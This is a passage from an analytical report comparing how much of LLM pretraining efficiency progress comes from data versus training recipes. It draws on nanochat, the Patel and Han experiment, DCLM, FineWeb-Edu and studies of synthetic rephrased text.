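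Byrnes treats systems work separately and argues that it can't produce exponential progress for long, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. In the first version of the post, Byrnes nevertheless put the possible gain from such work as high as 20-fold, and several readers objected. One listed the share of their chips' theoretical speed that large training runs had achieved: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure in the list was 55%, so the whole range was less than 2-fold. Another pointed out that FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, speeds up that part of the network about 3-fold but not the rest. The same reader noted that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPU chips, which typically run closer to their theoretical speed than Nvidia's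 chips do.

Byrnes rewrote the post in February 2026. In the new version, Byrnes puts the possible gain over a hasty early implementation on the same hardware at 20-fold, and the gain that might remain many months later at about 3-fold. Byrnes also accepts that the share of theoretical speed achieved has stayed roughly constant. Byrnes raised the estimate for recipes from 3- to 5-fold to 10-fold after readers listed techniques that the ablations had left out.

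### How nanochat became 600 times cheaper than GPT-2

The speedrun can't measure the effect of better data, but Byrnes tests the whole account on nanochat, where the data did change. Karpathy released nanochat, a compact program for training and running a small chatbot, in October 2025. At launch, it took about 12 hours on eight H100s to slightly outperform GPT-2 (Willison, 2025). By the end of January 2026 it took 3.04 hours, and Karpathy says many of the improvements came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

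Karpathy's comparison is with the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI trained it on 32 TPUs for 168 hours, and at $8 per TPU-hour that comes to about $43,000. The nanochat run cost about $73 and scored slightly higher on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
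|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year |
| Better recipe | 5 | Byrnes's estimate |
| Better systems | 2.5 | Byrnes's estimate |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's estimate |
| Product | 600 | |

A large data factor is plausible. OpenAI collected GPT-2's corpus, WebText, from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, and educational pages should help with both.

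But the last three factors are guesses, and Byrnes chose them to multiply to 600. Byrnes wanted to see whether the saving could fit the broader account, and says the split "might be something like" this. Byrnes also adjusted the split when revising the rest of the post. A factor of 10 for the recipe and 4 for data would fit equally well, so the table isn't evidence that data contributed more than the recipe.

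Byrnes's split can be partly checked against published figures. Byrnes's factors for better recipes and better data, which save FLOPs, multiply to 40, and those for cheaper hardware and better systems, which lower the price of each FLOP, multiply to 15. Nanochat's documentation on Mintlify gives 4.33e19 FLOPs for the three-hour run. GPT-2's total is uncertain because OpenAI never published how many times it went through its corpus of about 10 billion tokens. Ten passes would mean about 9e20 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, which is 21 times nanochat's total and would leave a factor of about 28 for hardware and systems. Twenty passes would give factors of 42 and 14, close to Byrnes's. Gundlach uses 10 passes, and other estimates range from 12 to 100.

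These totals combine the effects of data and recipes, but Gundlach offers some evidence on data. Karpathy matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with roughly 100 billion tokens for the original. Fewer than 10 billion were enough to match the smallest GPT-2, about a 10-fold saving. Gundlach concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it," and attributes much of the saving to OpenAI's repeated passes over a small corpus and its poor choice of how much text to use. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, at a fixed corpus size, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

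If the saving in FLOPs is 21- to 42-fold and data accounts for a factor of 2 to 4, the recipe accounts for the remaining factor of 5 to 21. On these figures, the recipe contributed more than data, the reverse of Byrnes's ranking. The split depends on the definition of data progress, which here includes a larger supply of fresh text, so some of what Gundlach calls better use of data counts as data. The evidence also comes from HellaSwag rather than CORE, and FineWeb-Edu may suit HellaSwag unusually well. Gundlach is more sympathetic to the view that data drives most progress on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

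Measuring the split would take four sets of training runs, with GPT-2's recipe and nanochat's recipe each run on both WebText and FineWeb-Edu. Each combination would need runs at several compute budgets to find how many FLOPs it takes to reach GPT-2's CORE score. The results would give separate multipliers for the recipe and the data, and show how much of the gain depends on combining them. Timing the old and new software on the same chips would give the systems factor. OpenAI never released WebText, so researchers would have to use a reconstruction, but the runs would be cheap at nanochat's prices.

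## Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora: the Patel and Han experiment

Separating the effects of data and recipes in a case like nanochat would require training models with old and new recipes on both old and new text. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger experiment of this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which is the most direct test so far. They took a public recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and corpus.

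### How the experiment worked

Each recipe represents the publicly known techniques of its year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over those years, developers changed the optimiser, the normalisation, the activation function, the encoding of word order and the initialisation (the parameters' starting values).

The first corpus is OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's WebText with only about 9 billion tokens. The last is UltraFineWeb, which was filtered from far larger web scrapes using a classifier trained to pick out pages likely to improve a model.

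Patel and Han trained models with compute budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOPs, enough for models of about 29 million to 290 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate, which matters because a badly tuned old recipe can make a newer one look twice as good as it is, as Wen's group found with AdamW. They also repeated runs with different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and other random choices, to reduce noise in the results.

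Loss on a fixed text isn't a fair way to compare corpora, so Patel and Han scored the models with OLMES, a standard set of ten benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. The benchmarks are fairly easy, because models this small would do little better than guess on hard questions.

Patel and Han plot benchmark score against compute for each combination of recipe and corpus, and read the multipliers off these curves. Suppose a model trained on OpenWebText with 1e19 FLOPs reaches a certain score, and the same recipe reaches that score on UltraFineWeb with 8.3e17 FLOPs. The newer corpus then has a multiplier of 12. A model of about 83 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens of UltraFineWeb would match one of 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

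### Twelvefold from data, 3.7-fold from recipes

Patel and Han found these gains at 1e19 FLOPs:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51-fold |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57-fold |

The figure of 15 is the joint yearly rate compounded over six years.

The error bars on their charts show one standard deviation, so if the errors are normally distributed, about a third of repeated measurements would fall outside them. Improvement from year to year was also uneven. The Pile corpus and the recipe for NeoX, a 2022 model from the research group EleutherAI, are out of line with the other corpora and recipes. The Pile includes a lot of code, scientific papers and legal text, so a score on everyday English questions is a poor measure of its overall value.

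Patel and Han say that data gave 3.24 times more efficiency gain than recipes, which is the corpus multiplier of 12.0 divided by the recipe multiplier of 3.7. But multipliers compound, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much more it contributed. For example, a recipe with a multiplier of 1 contributes nothing, yet by this method it would count as contributing a twelfth as much as a corpus with a multiplier of 12. On a logarithmic scale, the corpus alone gives 1.9 times as much progress as the recipe alone.

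The result supports Anson Ho's suggestion in the Epoch AI post that most software progress may come from better data. It is also close to Byrnes's guess for nanochat in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which was 8-fold from data and 5-fold from the recipe. It disagrees with Gundlach's suspicion that better text alone contributed only a factor of 2 to 4 for nanochat. However, Gundlach relied mainly on HellaSwag, while OLMES also covers school science and general knowledge, where carefully selected pages may help more.

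The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is small compared with the roughly 30-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun by early 2026. Scale can't explain the gap, because Karpathy's original run used about 7e18 FLOPs, close to Patel and Han's largest budget. But the speedrun's contestants tuned their methods to one small model, used techniques such as Muon that OLMo-2 doesn't have, and measured progress by loss on web text instead of scores on questions. The 3.7-fold gain is therefore what small models get from the recipes that developers published for large ones, and better recipes for small models clearly exist.

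The combined rate is also slower than most estimates from published models. A gain of 1.57-fold a year halves the compute needed every 18 months, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 8 months. The slower rate is within their interval of 2 to 22 months, but over six years, halving every 8 months would reduce the compute needed about 500-fold, compared with 15-fold at Patel and Han's rate.

### Do the two gains multiply?

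Patel and Han say that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, so that a developer doesn't need a particular corpus to benefit from a new recipe. If the multipliers were fully independent, the combined saving from the newest recipe and the newest corpus would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. The saving implied by the joint rate is only a third of that.

Their evidence for independence is a statistical fit to the benchmark scores. At a budget of 3.16e18 FLOPs, they predicted each combination's score by adding one number for its recipe and another for its corpus. These predictions explained 88% of the variation in scores.

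A good fit of this kind doesn't show that the multipliers multiply. Consider just the oldest and newest recipes and corpora, assuming for the moment that the gains of 12 and 3.7 both start from the 2019 pair:

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 recipe** | 1 | 12 |
| **2025 recipe** | 3.7 | 15 |

If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an additive model of these four combinations explains 94% of the variation in scores, more than the 88% that Patel and Han report, even though the combined gain is only a third of the product. The model fits well because the old pair is much worse than the others and the new corpus helps a lot with either recipe. The interaction greatly changes the combined gain even though it accounts for little of the variation in scores.

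Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying compute only if the curves of score against log compute are straight and parallel. If the curve is steeper for one corpus than for another, the same improvement in score corresponds to a different multiplier on each. The fit also used runs at a single compute budget, while a multiplier compares runs with different budgets.

The missing factor of three could arise because the newer recipe's gain depends on scale. The 2019 pair reaches its score with 1e19 FLOPs, so the newest pair would have to reach the same score with 2.3e17 to save 44-fold. The newer corpus reduces the compute needed to 8.3e17, and the recipe would then have to save another factor of 3.7 in a run twelve times smaller. If the recipe helps less in smaller runs, the combined saving will be less than 44-fold, even if the recipe and corpus don't affect each other.

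Noise could also explain some of the gap. If ten times the compute adds about 5 points to a score, three times the compute adds only about 2.4 points. Averaging ten benchmarks and several seeds should make a chance error that large uncommon, but the combined estimate depends on how accurately a few particular combinations were scored.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that better data makes the differences between architectures more meaningful, because models learn more skills from it with the same training budget. It compares architectures in models with up to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same strong mix of data. It also cites an earlier result that, with careful tuning, architectural differences can almost disappear in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Training at that scale takes nearly 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest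 run, so their experiment might have missed some of the gains from better architecture.

### A Shapley split

If two gains don't multiply, the share of credit each one gets depends on which comes first, even on a logarithmic scale. Starting from the 2019 pair, adopting both the new corpus and the new recipe gives a combined gain of 15. A developer who adopts the corpus first gains a factor of 12 from it, then a further factor of only 15/12, or 1.25, from the recipe. If the recipe comes first, it gives a factor of 3.7, and the corpus gives a further 15/3.7, or about 4.1.

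A Shapley split averages the two orders. Using natural logarithms, the total gain is ln 15 = 2.71, and the contributions are:

Data: (ln 12 + ln 4.05)/2 = (2.48 + 1.40)/2 = 1.94

Recipe: (ln 3.7 + ln 1.25)/2 = (1.31 + 0.22)/2 = 0.77

Data therefore accounts for about 72% of the logarithmic gain and the recipe for 28%. These shares correspond to multipliers of about 7.0 for data and 2.1 for the recipe, which multiply to 15. Data accounts for more than half of the gain in either order, with 92% if it is counted first and 52% if it is counted second. If the gains had been fully independent, the total would have been 44-fold and data would have accounted for about 66%.

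The calculation assumes that the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 are both measured from the 2019 pair, which is not entirely clear from Patel and Han's published numbers. Their grid of scores uses the 2019 pair as its baseline, but they also cite NeoX's loss on FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 corpus, so at least some recipe comparisons used modern text.

Setting aside noise and changes with scale, the separate gains are consistent with the 15-fold joint gain only if both start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, or if both were measured with the other component already at its 2025 version. If Patel and Han had instead measured the corpus gain with the 2019 recipe and the recipe gain on the 2025 corpus, a developer who adopted the new corpus and then the new recipe would get a total gain of 12 × 3.7, or 44-fold. The figures would also contradict the joint gain if each were an average over the old and new versions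 of the other component.

The Shapley split is the same in both cases, because averaging over the two orders uses the same four numbers. If both gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, the new recipe and corpus overlap, and each reduces the value of the other. If each gain was measured with the other component up to date, each increases the value of the other, and the new corpus would give a saving of only about 4-fold with the old recipe but 12-fold with the new one. The estimate of 72% is therefore more reliable than any claim about whether recipes and data help or hinder each other.

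### Enough text for everyone

At 1e19 FLOPs, the largest models train on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, the smallest corpus. No run of this size exhausts any of the corpora, so the 12-fold gain comes entirely from what the text contains, not from the thousandfold growth in public corpora since 2019.

The amount of text would also matter in larger runs. The results of Muennighoff's group suggest that four passes over OpenWebText would be nearly as good as the same amount of new text. They would provide 36 billion tokens, enough for about 4e20 FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter. Sixteen passes, about the useful limit, would be enough for about 6e21 FLOPs. A run of 1e26 FLOPs would need about 18 trillion tokens, or some 2,000 passes. OpenWebText would be almost useless at that scale, however good its pages were, and a developer would gain a great deal by replacing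 it with a larger corpus of the same quality.

The 12-fold figure therefore underestimates the benefit of a modern corpus in a large run. But it may overestimate the benefit of careful selection, because Patel and Han suspect that large models have enough capacity to learn from text that would be wasted on small ones. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it more often.

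Modern training runs are so much larger that neither effect is easy to predict from these results. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run as of mid-2026, at about 5e26 FLOPs, which is 50 million times Patel and Han's largest budget. Some leading models use less. In December 2026, the Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOPs each, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But 1e26 FLOPs is still 10 million times Patel and Han's budget. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov comments there that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

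Gains from recipes may also change over this range. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some scale-dependent methods do harm in small runs. In the tests by Tian's group, the advantage of mixtures of experts grew with compute. Patel and Han's recipe gain does not include that advantage, because OLMo-2 is a dense model.

### Ten easy tests

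Patel and Han acknowledge that their benchmarks cover only fairly easy questions in English. Scores would barely rise if a corpus improved a model's programming or advanced mathematics, or if a recipe helped it use long documents. This could matter a great deal, since Qwen3's lead over Llama 2 at equal compute was very small on MMLU but very large in competition mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks may also favour data over recipes, because developers of recent corpora often choose their filters using questions like those in Patel and Han's test. They train small models on the filtered text, score them on the questions, and keep the filter that gives the best scores. UltraFineWeb's classifier is designed to find text that improves performance. Developers of recipes for large models have other goals, such as keeping training stable, and usually judge progress by loss.

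The version of a recipe with the lowest loss may not have the highest benchmark score. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a set of pretraining runs with final losses within 1% of the lowest, where the run with the lowest loss and the run with the highest benchmark score used different settings. Patel and Han chose model sizes by loss but compared the models by benchmark scores, so some combinations may not have had the best size for the test. This probably adds noise more than it favours data or algorithms.

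Every model used the same tokeniser and the same context length, which is the amount of preceding text it could use. This makes the comparison cleaner but excludes two kinds of recipe improvement. If the 1.6-fold gain that Gundlach's group assumed for better tokenisers were independent of the other gains, it would raise the recipe multiplier from 3.7 to nearly 6. The value of longer contexts is harder to express as a multiplier, and short questions would hardly reveal it.

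Patel and Han also did not test whether synthetic data can extend a corpus without making the resulting models worse. This is a large omission on the data side because AI companies use synthetic data widely. The experiment measures progress in selecting text from the web, so it can't confirm what Ho suggested about synthetic text and distillation.

### Recipes that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han think work on recipes still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, rather than because it achieved the same performance with less. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and communication between chips can become too slow. They compare small models to sailboats, which can carry only carefully chosen cargo, and large ones to container ships.

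They cite an essay on Millidge's website, *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which develops the argument one component at a time. One example is QK-Norm, which both OLMo-2 and Qwen3 use. Attention gives every earlier token a score, then exponentiates the scores to set each token's weight. Each score is a sum with one term for each number in the vectors being compared, so scores tend to vary more in larger models. Exponentiation magnifies the differences until the numbers become too large or too small for the chip's number format and training becomes unstable. QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling the vectors before they are compared. According to the essay, it has little effect on the loss of small models but is vital for stable training of large ones. An experiment at 1e19 FLOPs would therefore give it a multiplier of about 1.

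Other components remove different limits. Grouped-query attention reduces how much data chips must read from memory, which is much slower than calculating, and this helped developers extend contexts from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. The largest mixtures of experts have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in the largest dense models. Sparse attention helps further with long texts by using a small attention block that takes little compute to choose which earlier tokens the main block reads.

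A multiplier can capture at least some of these benefits. The essay suggests that bottlenecks are usually inefficiencies that start small and compound as models grow, rather than hard limits. The gain from removing one therefore grows with scale, and a multiplier measured in a large enough run would include it. If the old recipe fails completely at some scale, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, and the multiplier there is infinite. Patel and Han's argument is then mostly a reason to expect the recipe multiplier to be much larger than 3.7 in the biggest runs.

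How much larger is unknown, because nobody has tried the GPT-2 recipe at today's largest budgets to see where it fails. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and used about 3e23 FLOPs, some 30,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. The old recipe still worked at that size, though it may have wasted a lot of compute.

Several of the improvements that first made scaling possible also came before 2019, so the experiment couldn't have measured them. GPT-2 was already a transformer with residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total so that the training signal survives through many layers. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) also lists adaptive optimisers such as Adam as a requirement, because simpler ones fail in large runs, and GPT-2's recipe already included one. The essay describes systems and infrastructure as often the hardest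 remaining problem in practice, though work on them doesn't count as software progress here.

Data can make scale usable in the same way. According to the essay on architecture research, a model can stop improving with more compute if it has too little data or if the data is too simple. Even with a perfect recipe, a model trained on OpenWebText would run out of useful text well before it reached GPT-3's training budget. The argument suggests that data and recipes are both worth more in large runs than in an experiment on small ones, but it gives no way to tell which gains value faster with scale. So it doesn't clearly shift credit from data to recipes.

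### A proposed follow-up

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of Patel and Han's experiment. A project that would study many of the same questions was seeking donations on Manifund, a website for funding research, before their post came out.

The proposal's main comparison would train models on a corpus from each year between 2014 and 2026, keeping the recipe fixed, including the tokeniser, numerical precision and training code. This would extend the record back to five years before OpenWebText. The results could depend on which recipe is fixed, because a corpus may help more with some recipes than with others. To address this, a second experiment would cross old and new data with old and new algorithms, then calculate a Shapley split from the measured savings. It would measure the combined gain by comparing the four pairs, instead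 of deriving it from separate yearly rates.

Other planned runs would compare raw web text with deduplicated, filtered and enriched versions at several scales, and remove steps from a modern data pipeline one at a time. To test synthetic data, which Patel and Han left out, the project would also have models of different ability write training text and measure how well other models learn from it. Holding every setting fixed can bias the comparison, though, because the best learning rate or model size may differ between corpora, and a corpus that happened to suit the chosen settings would look better than it is.

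## One recipe trained on different corpora: DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and rewritten text

Patel and Han measured the 12-fold data gain by comparing finished corpora, which differ in many ways at once. Other researchers have kept the training recipe fixed and changed one corpus-building step at a time, which shows where such gains come from. Nearly all the corpora in these experiments start from Common Crawl, so they differ mainly in which pages their developers kept and how they cleaned them.

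### From web crawl to corpus

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of one such pipeline. The project, usually called DCLM, started with everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023, about 200 billion documents.

The first step is to extract the text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other clutter. Many early corpora used the extracted text that Common Crawl provides. Li and colleagues used a stricter extractor, which raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1 with the same recipe and filters. CORE is the set of tests Karpathy used for nanochat, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

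Simple rules then discard pages that aren't in English, come from blocked addresses, are very short or repeat themselves. In DCLM, these rules removed about 80% of the documents, most of them because of their language. Rules can also delete the bad lines and keep the rest of the page. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) found in *FLUX* that ordinary page-level rules cut their text by 45%. A version that filtered more of the text line by line kept 16% more than those rules and gave a higher benchmark score.

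The web also contains many copies of the same text. Li and colleagues dropped text that mostly repeated earlier text, using a Bloom filter, a compact record of which word sequences have already appeared. MinHash, another common method, gave almost the same score but was harder to run on very large collections. About 14% of the original documents remained after this step.

The last filter is a classifier, a small program that scores each page for quality. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web pages. The good examples were instructions with answers, from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses only words and pairs of words, so in effect it learns to recognise pages that read like clear explanations. Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring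 10%, which left 1.4% of the original documents, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

The choice of good examples for training the classifier had a large effect. A model with 6.9 billion parameters had a CORE score of 41.0 when its data was filtered by a classifier trained on questions and explanations, compared with 35.7 when the classifier was trained to recognise text like Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. More elaborate filters did worse than this simple classifier, including one that used a language model to predict whether each page would be useful. Human judgements of quality also poorly predicted which pages would help. Some of the gain may come from training on more text in question-and-answer form, since the good examples look more like a test than most web pages do.

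Developers often finish a corpus by adding sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. When a third of the text came from such sources, CORE rose by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, two older web corpora. It fell by 1.6 points for DCLM's own corpus, apparently because the filtered web pages were already better than the text that replaced them. But CORE doesn't focus on mathematics or programming, and Li and colleagues added text on both when they trained their largest model.

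Gowtham and colleagues measured how each step in their pipeline affected a model with 530 million parameters. The average benchmark score was 41.2 after text extraction, 42.4 after the rules, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after the classifier. Deduplication, which does not select text for quality, raised the score about as much as the classifier.

### The DCLM testbed

Li and colleagues also designed DCLM as a contest to build the best corpus. Participants can draw on a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens and must train a model with a fixed recipe at one of five scales, from 2e19 to 1.1e22 FLOPs. They then test the model on a standard set of 53 evaluations.

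The project ran 416 experiments. The ranking of corpora in small models predicted the ranking in large ones well, with a correlation of 0.92 between scores at 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues report that improvements to the corpus were largely independent of the training settings. They didn't have enough compute to repeat many runs with different random seeds, so small differences between corpora may be noise.

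DCLM's best-known results compare models trained on its corpus with Meta's Llama models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 57.1 on CORE and 63.7% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 57.6 and 66.2%, but used 6.6 times as much compute. Another DCLM model, trained on 280 billion tokens, beat Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the text, because Meta used its own recipes and trained its models on more tokens per parameter. According to the loss formula applied earlier to Qwen3-4B, the difference in tokens per parameter alone would account for a factor of about 2.5 in the comparison with Llama 3 and about 1.75 in the one with Llama 2. That leaves factors of about 2.6 and 4, respectively, for the text and all other differences.

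Li and colleagues checked whether leaked test questions could explain the MMLU scores. They removed passages containing both the last sentence of an MMLU question and one of its answer options, then retrained a model. It scored 52.7%, slightly higher than the 51.8% scored by the model trained with those passages. This check would miss most reworded questions.

### Threefold or tenfold?

Gundlach and colleagues based their 3-fold figure for data on the older corpora in the DCLM study, but they also say that DCLM claims a 10-fold efficiency gain for its own corpus. The scores from DCLM's fixed recipe show that the two figures are compatible.

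DCLM's corpus gave a CORE score of 31.1 at 2.4e20 FLOPs and 44.1 at 5.7e21. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute between those points, it is possible to estimate how much compute this corpus needs to match each of the others:

| Corpus | CORE score at 5.7e21 FLOPs | Compute for the same score with DCLM's corpus | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 | 5.1e20 | 11 |
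| Dolma | 35.0 | 6.2e20 | 9 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 | 6.7e20 | 8.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | 9.9e20 | 6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 1.5e21 | 3.7 |

These estimates are rough, partly because the lower of the two DCLM scores comes from an earlier version of the corpus, but they are consistent with both claims. The first four corpora are within a factor of 2 of each other in efficiency, while DCLM's corpus is 6 to 11 times as efficient as they are. The 3-fold figure is therefore reasonable for a history that stops in 2023, and a figure near 10 is reasonable for one that includes the new filters of 2024.

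The classifier accounts for only part of that jump. At 1.4 billion parameters, it raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2, about as much as doubling the compute would. Better text extraction and deduplication probably contributed much of the rest.

### FineWeb-Edu and its successors

FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, defines quality as educational value instead. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues first built FineWeb, a cleaned corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They then used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to score the educational value of about 450,000 of its pages from 0 to 5. Scoring every page this way would take far too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the scores and ran it on the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu keeps the high-scoring pages, which contain 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

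By the estimates in the table, FineWeb-Edu is about 3 times as efficient as C4, and DCLM's corpus is nearly 4 times as efficient as FineWeb-Edu. The gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's corpus depends on the test. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did well on textbook-style questions but scored 28.0% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while one trained on DCLM's corpus scored 39.2%.

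UltraFineWeb, the 2025 corpus in Patel and Han's experiment, doesn't appear to improve on DCLM. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a single recipe to train 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The average score across 12 benchmarks was 13.8 for DCLM's corpus, 13.0 for UltraFineWeb, 11.8 for the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates highest and 8.8 for those it rates lowest. Scores varied by at most about 0.5 points between random seeds, so DCLM's lead over UltraFineWeb is small but probably real on these tests.

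The newest methods for selecting web pages improve on DCLM, but by much less than DCLM improved on its predecessors. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Gowtham and colleagues matched the average score of DCLM's pipeline using 34% less compute, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. Even this gain may be overstated, because one of their two classifiers selects pages that resemble the training questions of the same nine benchmarks they used for evaluation.

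Models trained on CuraWeb, which balances quality against variety and repetition, scored 1.8 points higher than models trained on DCLM's corpus after 200 billion tokens and 2.0 points higher after a trillion. It is unclear how much extra compute would give the same gain.

Other work reduces the computation needed to select pages. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) groups similar pages into a tree of clusters and has a language model grade a sample from each cluster. If nearly all the sampled pages are good, or nearly all are bad, the method keeps or rejects the whole cluster accordingly. Otherwise it splits the cluster and samples again. Models with up to 4 billion parameters did significantly better when trained on the selected pages than on random pages from the same corpora. The method also did better than FineWeb-Edu's, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues call that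 comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models as graders.

Patel and Han point out that most of the corpora they tested are selections from the same Common Crawl, so there is a limit to how much selection can help. The small gains since 2024 are consistent with that. The larger gains that developers now report mostly involve changing the text as well as selecting it.

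### Rewriting pages with a model

Rephrasing is the most common way to make synthetic pretraining text. A language model is instructed to rewrite a web page in another form while keeping the same information. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, the model turns each page into a Wikipedia-style article. The new articles average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, and the student model trains on a mixture of both. Other instructions produce summaries, lists of facts, or questions and answers.

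Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus, according to Niklaus and colleagues. Several recent language models have used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining.

The largest published multipliers come from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. It says that training on its rephrased corpus, BeyondWeb, is up to 7.7 times as fast as training on open web data, and 2.7 times as fast as training on Nemotron's synthetic text. These figures suggest that Nemotron's text is about 3 times as efficient as the web data, although the company may have measured the two speed-ups at different scores. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic corpus. The smaller model used three eighths of the compute.

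DatologyAI's UberWeb results (2026) extend this work to 13 languages other than English. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) reports that models trained on a trillion tokens of the new corpus matched strong public models with 4 to 10 times less training compute. The public models used different recipes, and some had very different ratios of tokens to parameters. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter DatologyAI model did better than another company's 1.2-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the compute. But the other company had trained its model on 28 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 per parameter, to save compute when running it. The loss formula implies that this ratio alone could raise the training compute needed more than tenfold, though nobody fitted the formula to models trained for so long.

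The company's controlled experiments are more informative because they changed only the text. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in another language. Better English text raised scores in the other language by 3.9% on average, and improving both halves raised them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so the larger one would raise a score of 40 to about 47. The baseline text came from DCLM and FineWeb2, which are already heavily filtered, so the gains come on top of ordinary filtering. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from rephrasing, because the company also used new filters and a different mixture.

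### Independent tests of rephrasing

Niklaus and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, tested eight existing rephrasing instructions under identical conditions, training on an equal mix of rephrased text and highly rated FineWeb pages. Only one instruction, which asks for varied questions and answers, clearly beat DCLM's corpus, averaging 14.6 against 13.8. Two others roughly matched it, and five did worse. Nemotron's ready-made synthetic corpus scored 13.5, about the same as DCLM's. These independent results don't show the large advantage over filtered web text that DatologyAI's figures suggest, although the test did not include BeyondWeb itself.

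The researchers then wrote four instructions of their own, and all four beat DCLM's corpus. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems with worked solutions scored 15.3, as tables 14.8, as lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, and as tutorials 14.3. With a better rewriting model, the table version reached 17.2. Rephrasing can therefore help considerably, but the gain depends heavily on the instruction.

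With all four instructions, purely synthetic text scored lower than a mixture. The score for word problems fell only from 15.3 to 15.2, but tutorials alone scored 12.3, below DCLM's corpus. The losses were mainly on tests of common sense and everyday language. Each purely synthetic corpus still beat the highly rated web pages it was rewritten from, which scored 11.8 on their own.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 models, found that training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on the original web text. But training on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast. The natural text was unfiltered, so a good filter might have produced some of the same gain.

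The best proportion of synthetic text differs between the two studies. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores when 60 to 80% of the text was synthetic. They measured benchmark scores, not loss, and their synthetic text was mostly in formats that suit benchmarks. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by nearly 19 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag. They warn against confusing a better corpus with one whose format matches the tests. They found fewer overlaps with test questions in the rephrased text than in the original pages, so copied questions don't explain the gains.

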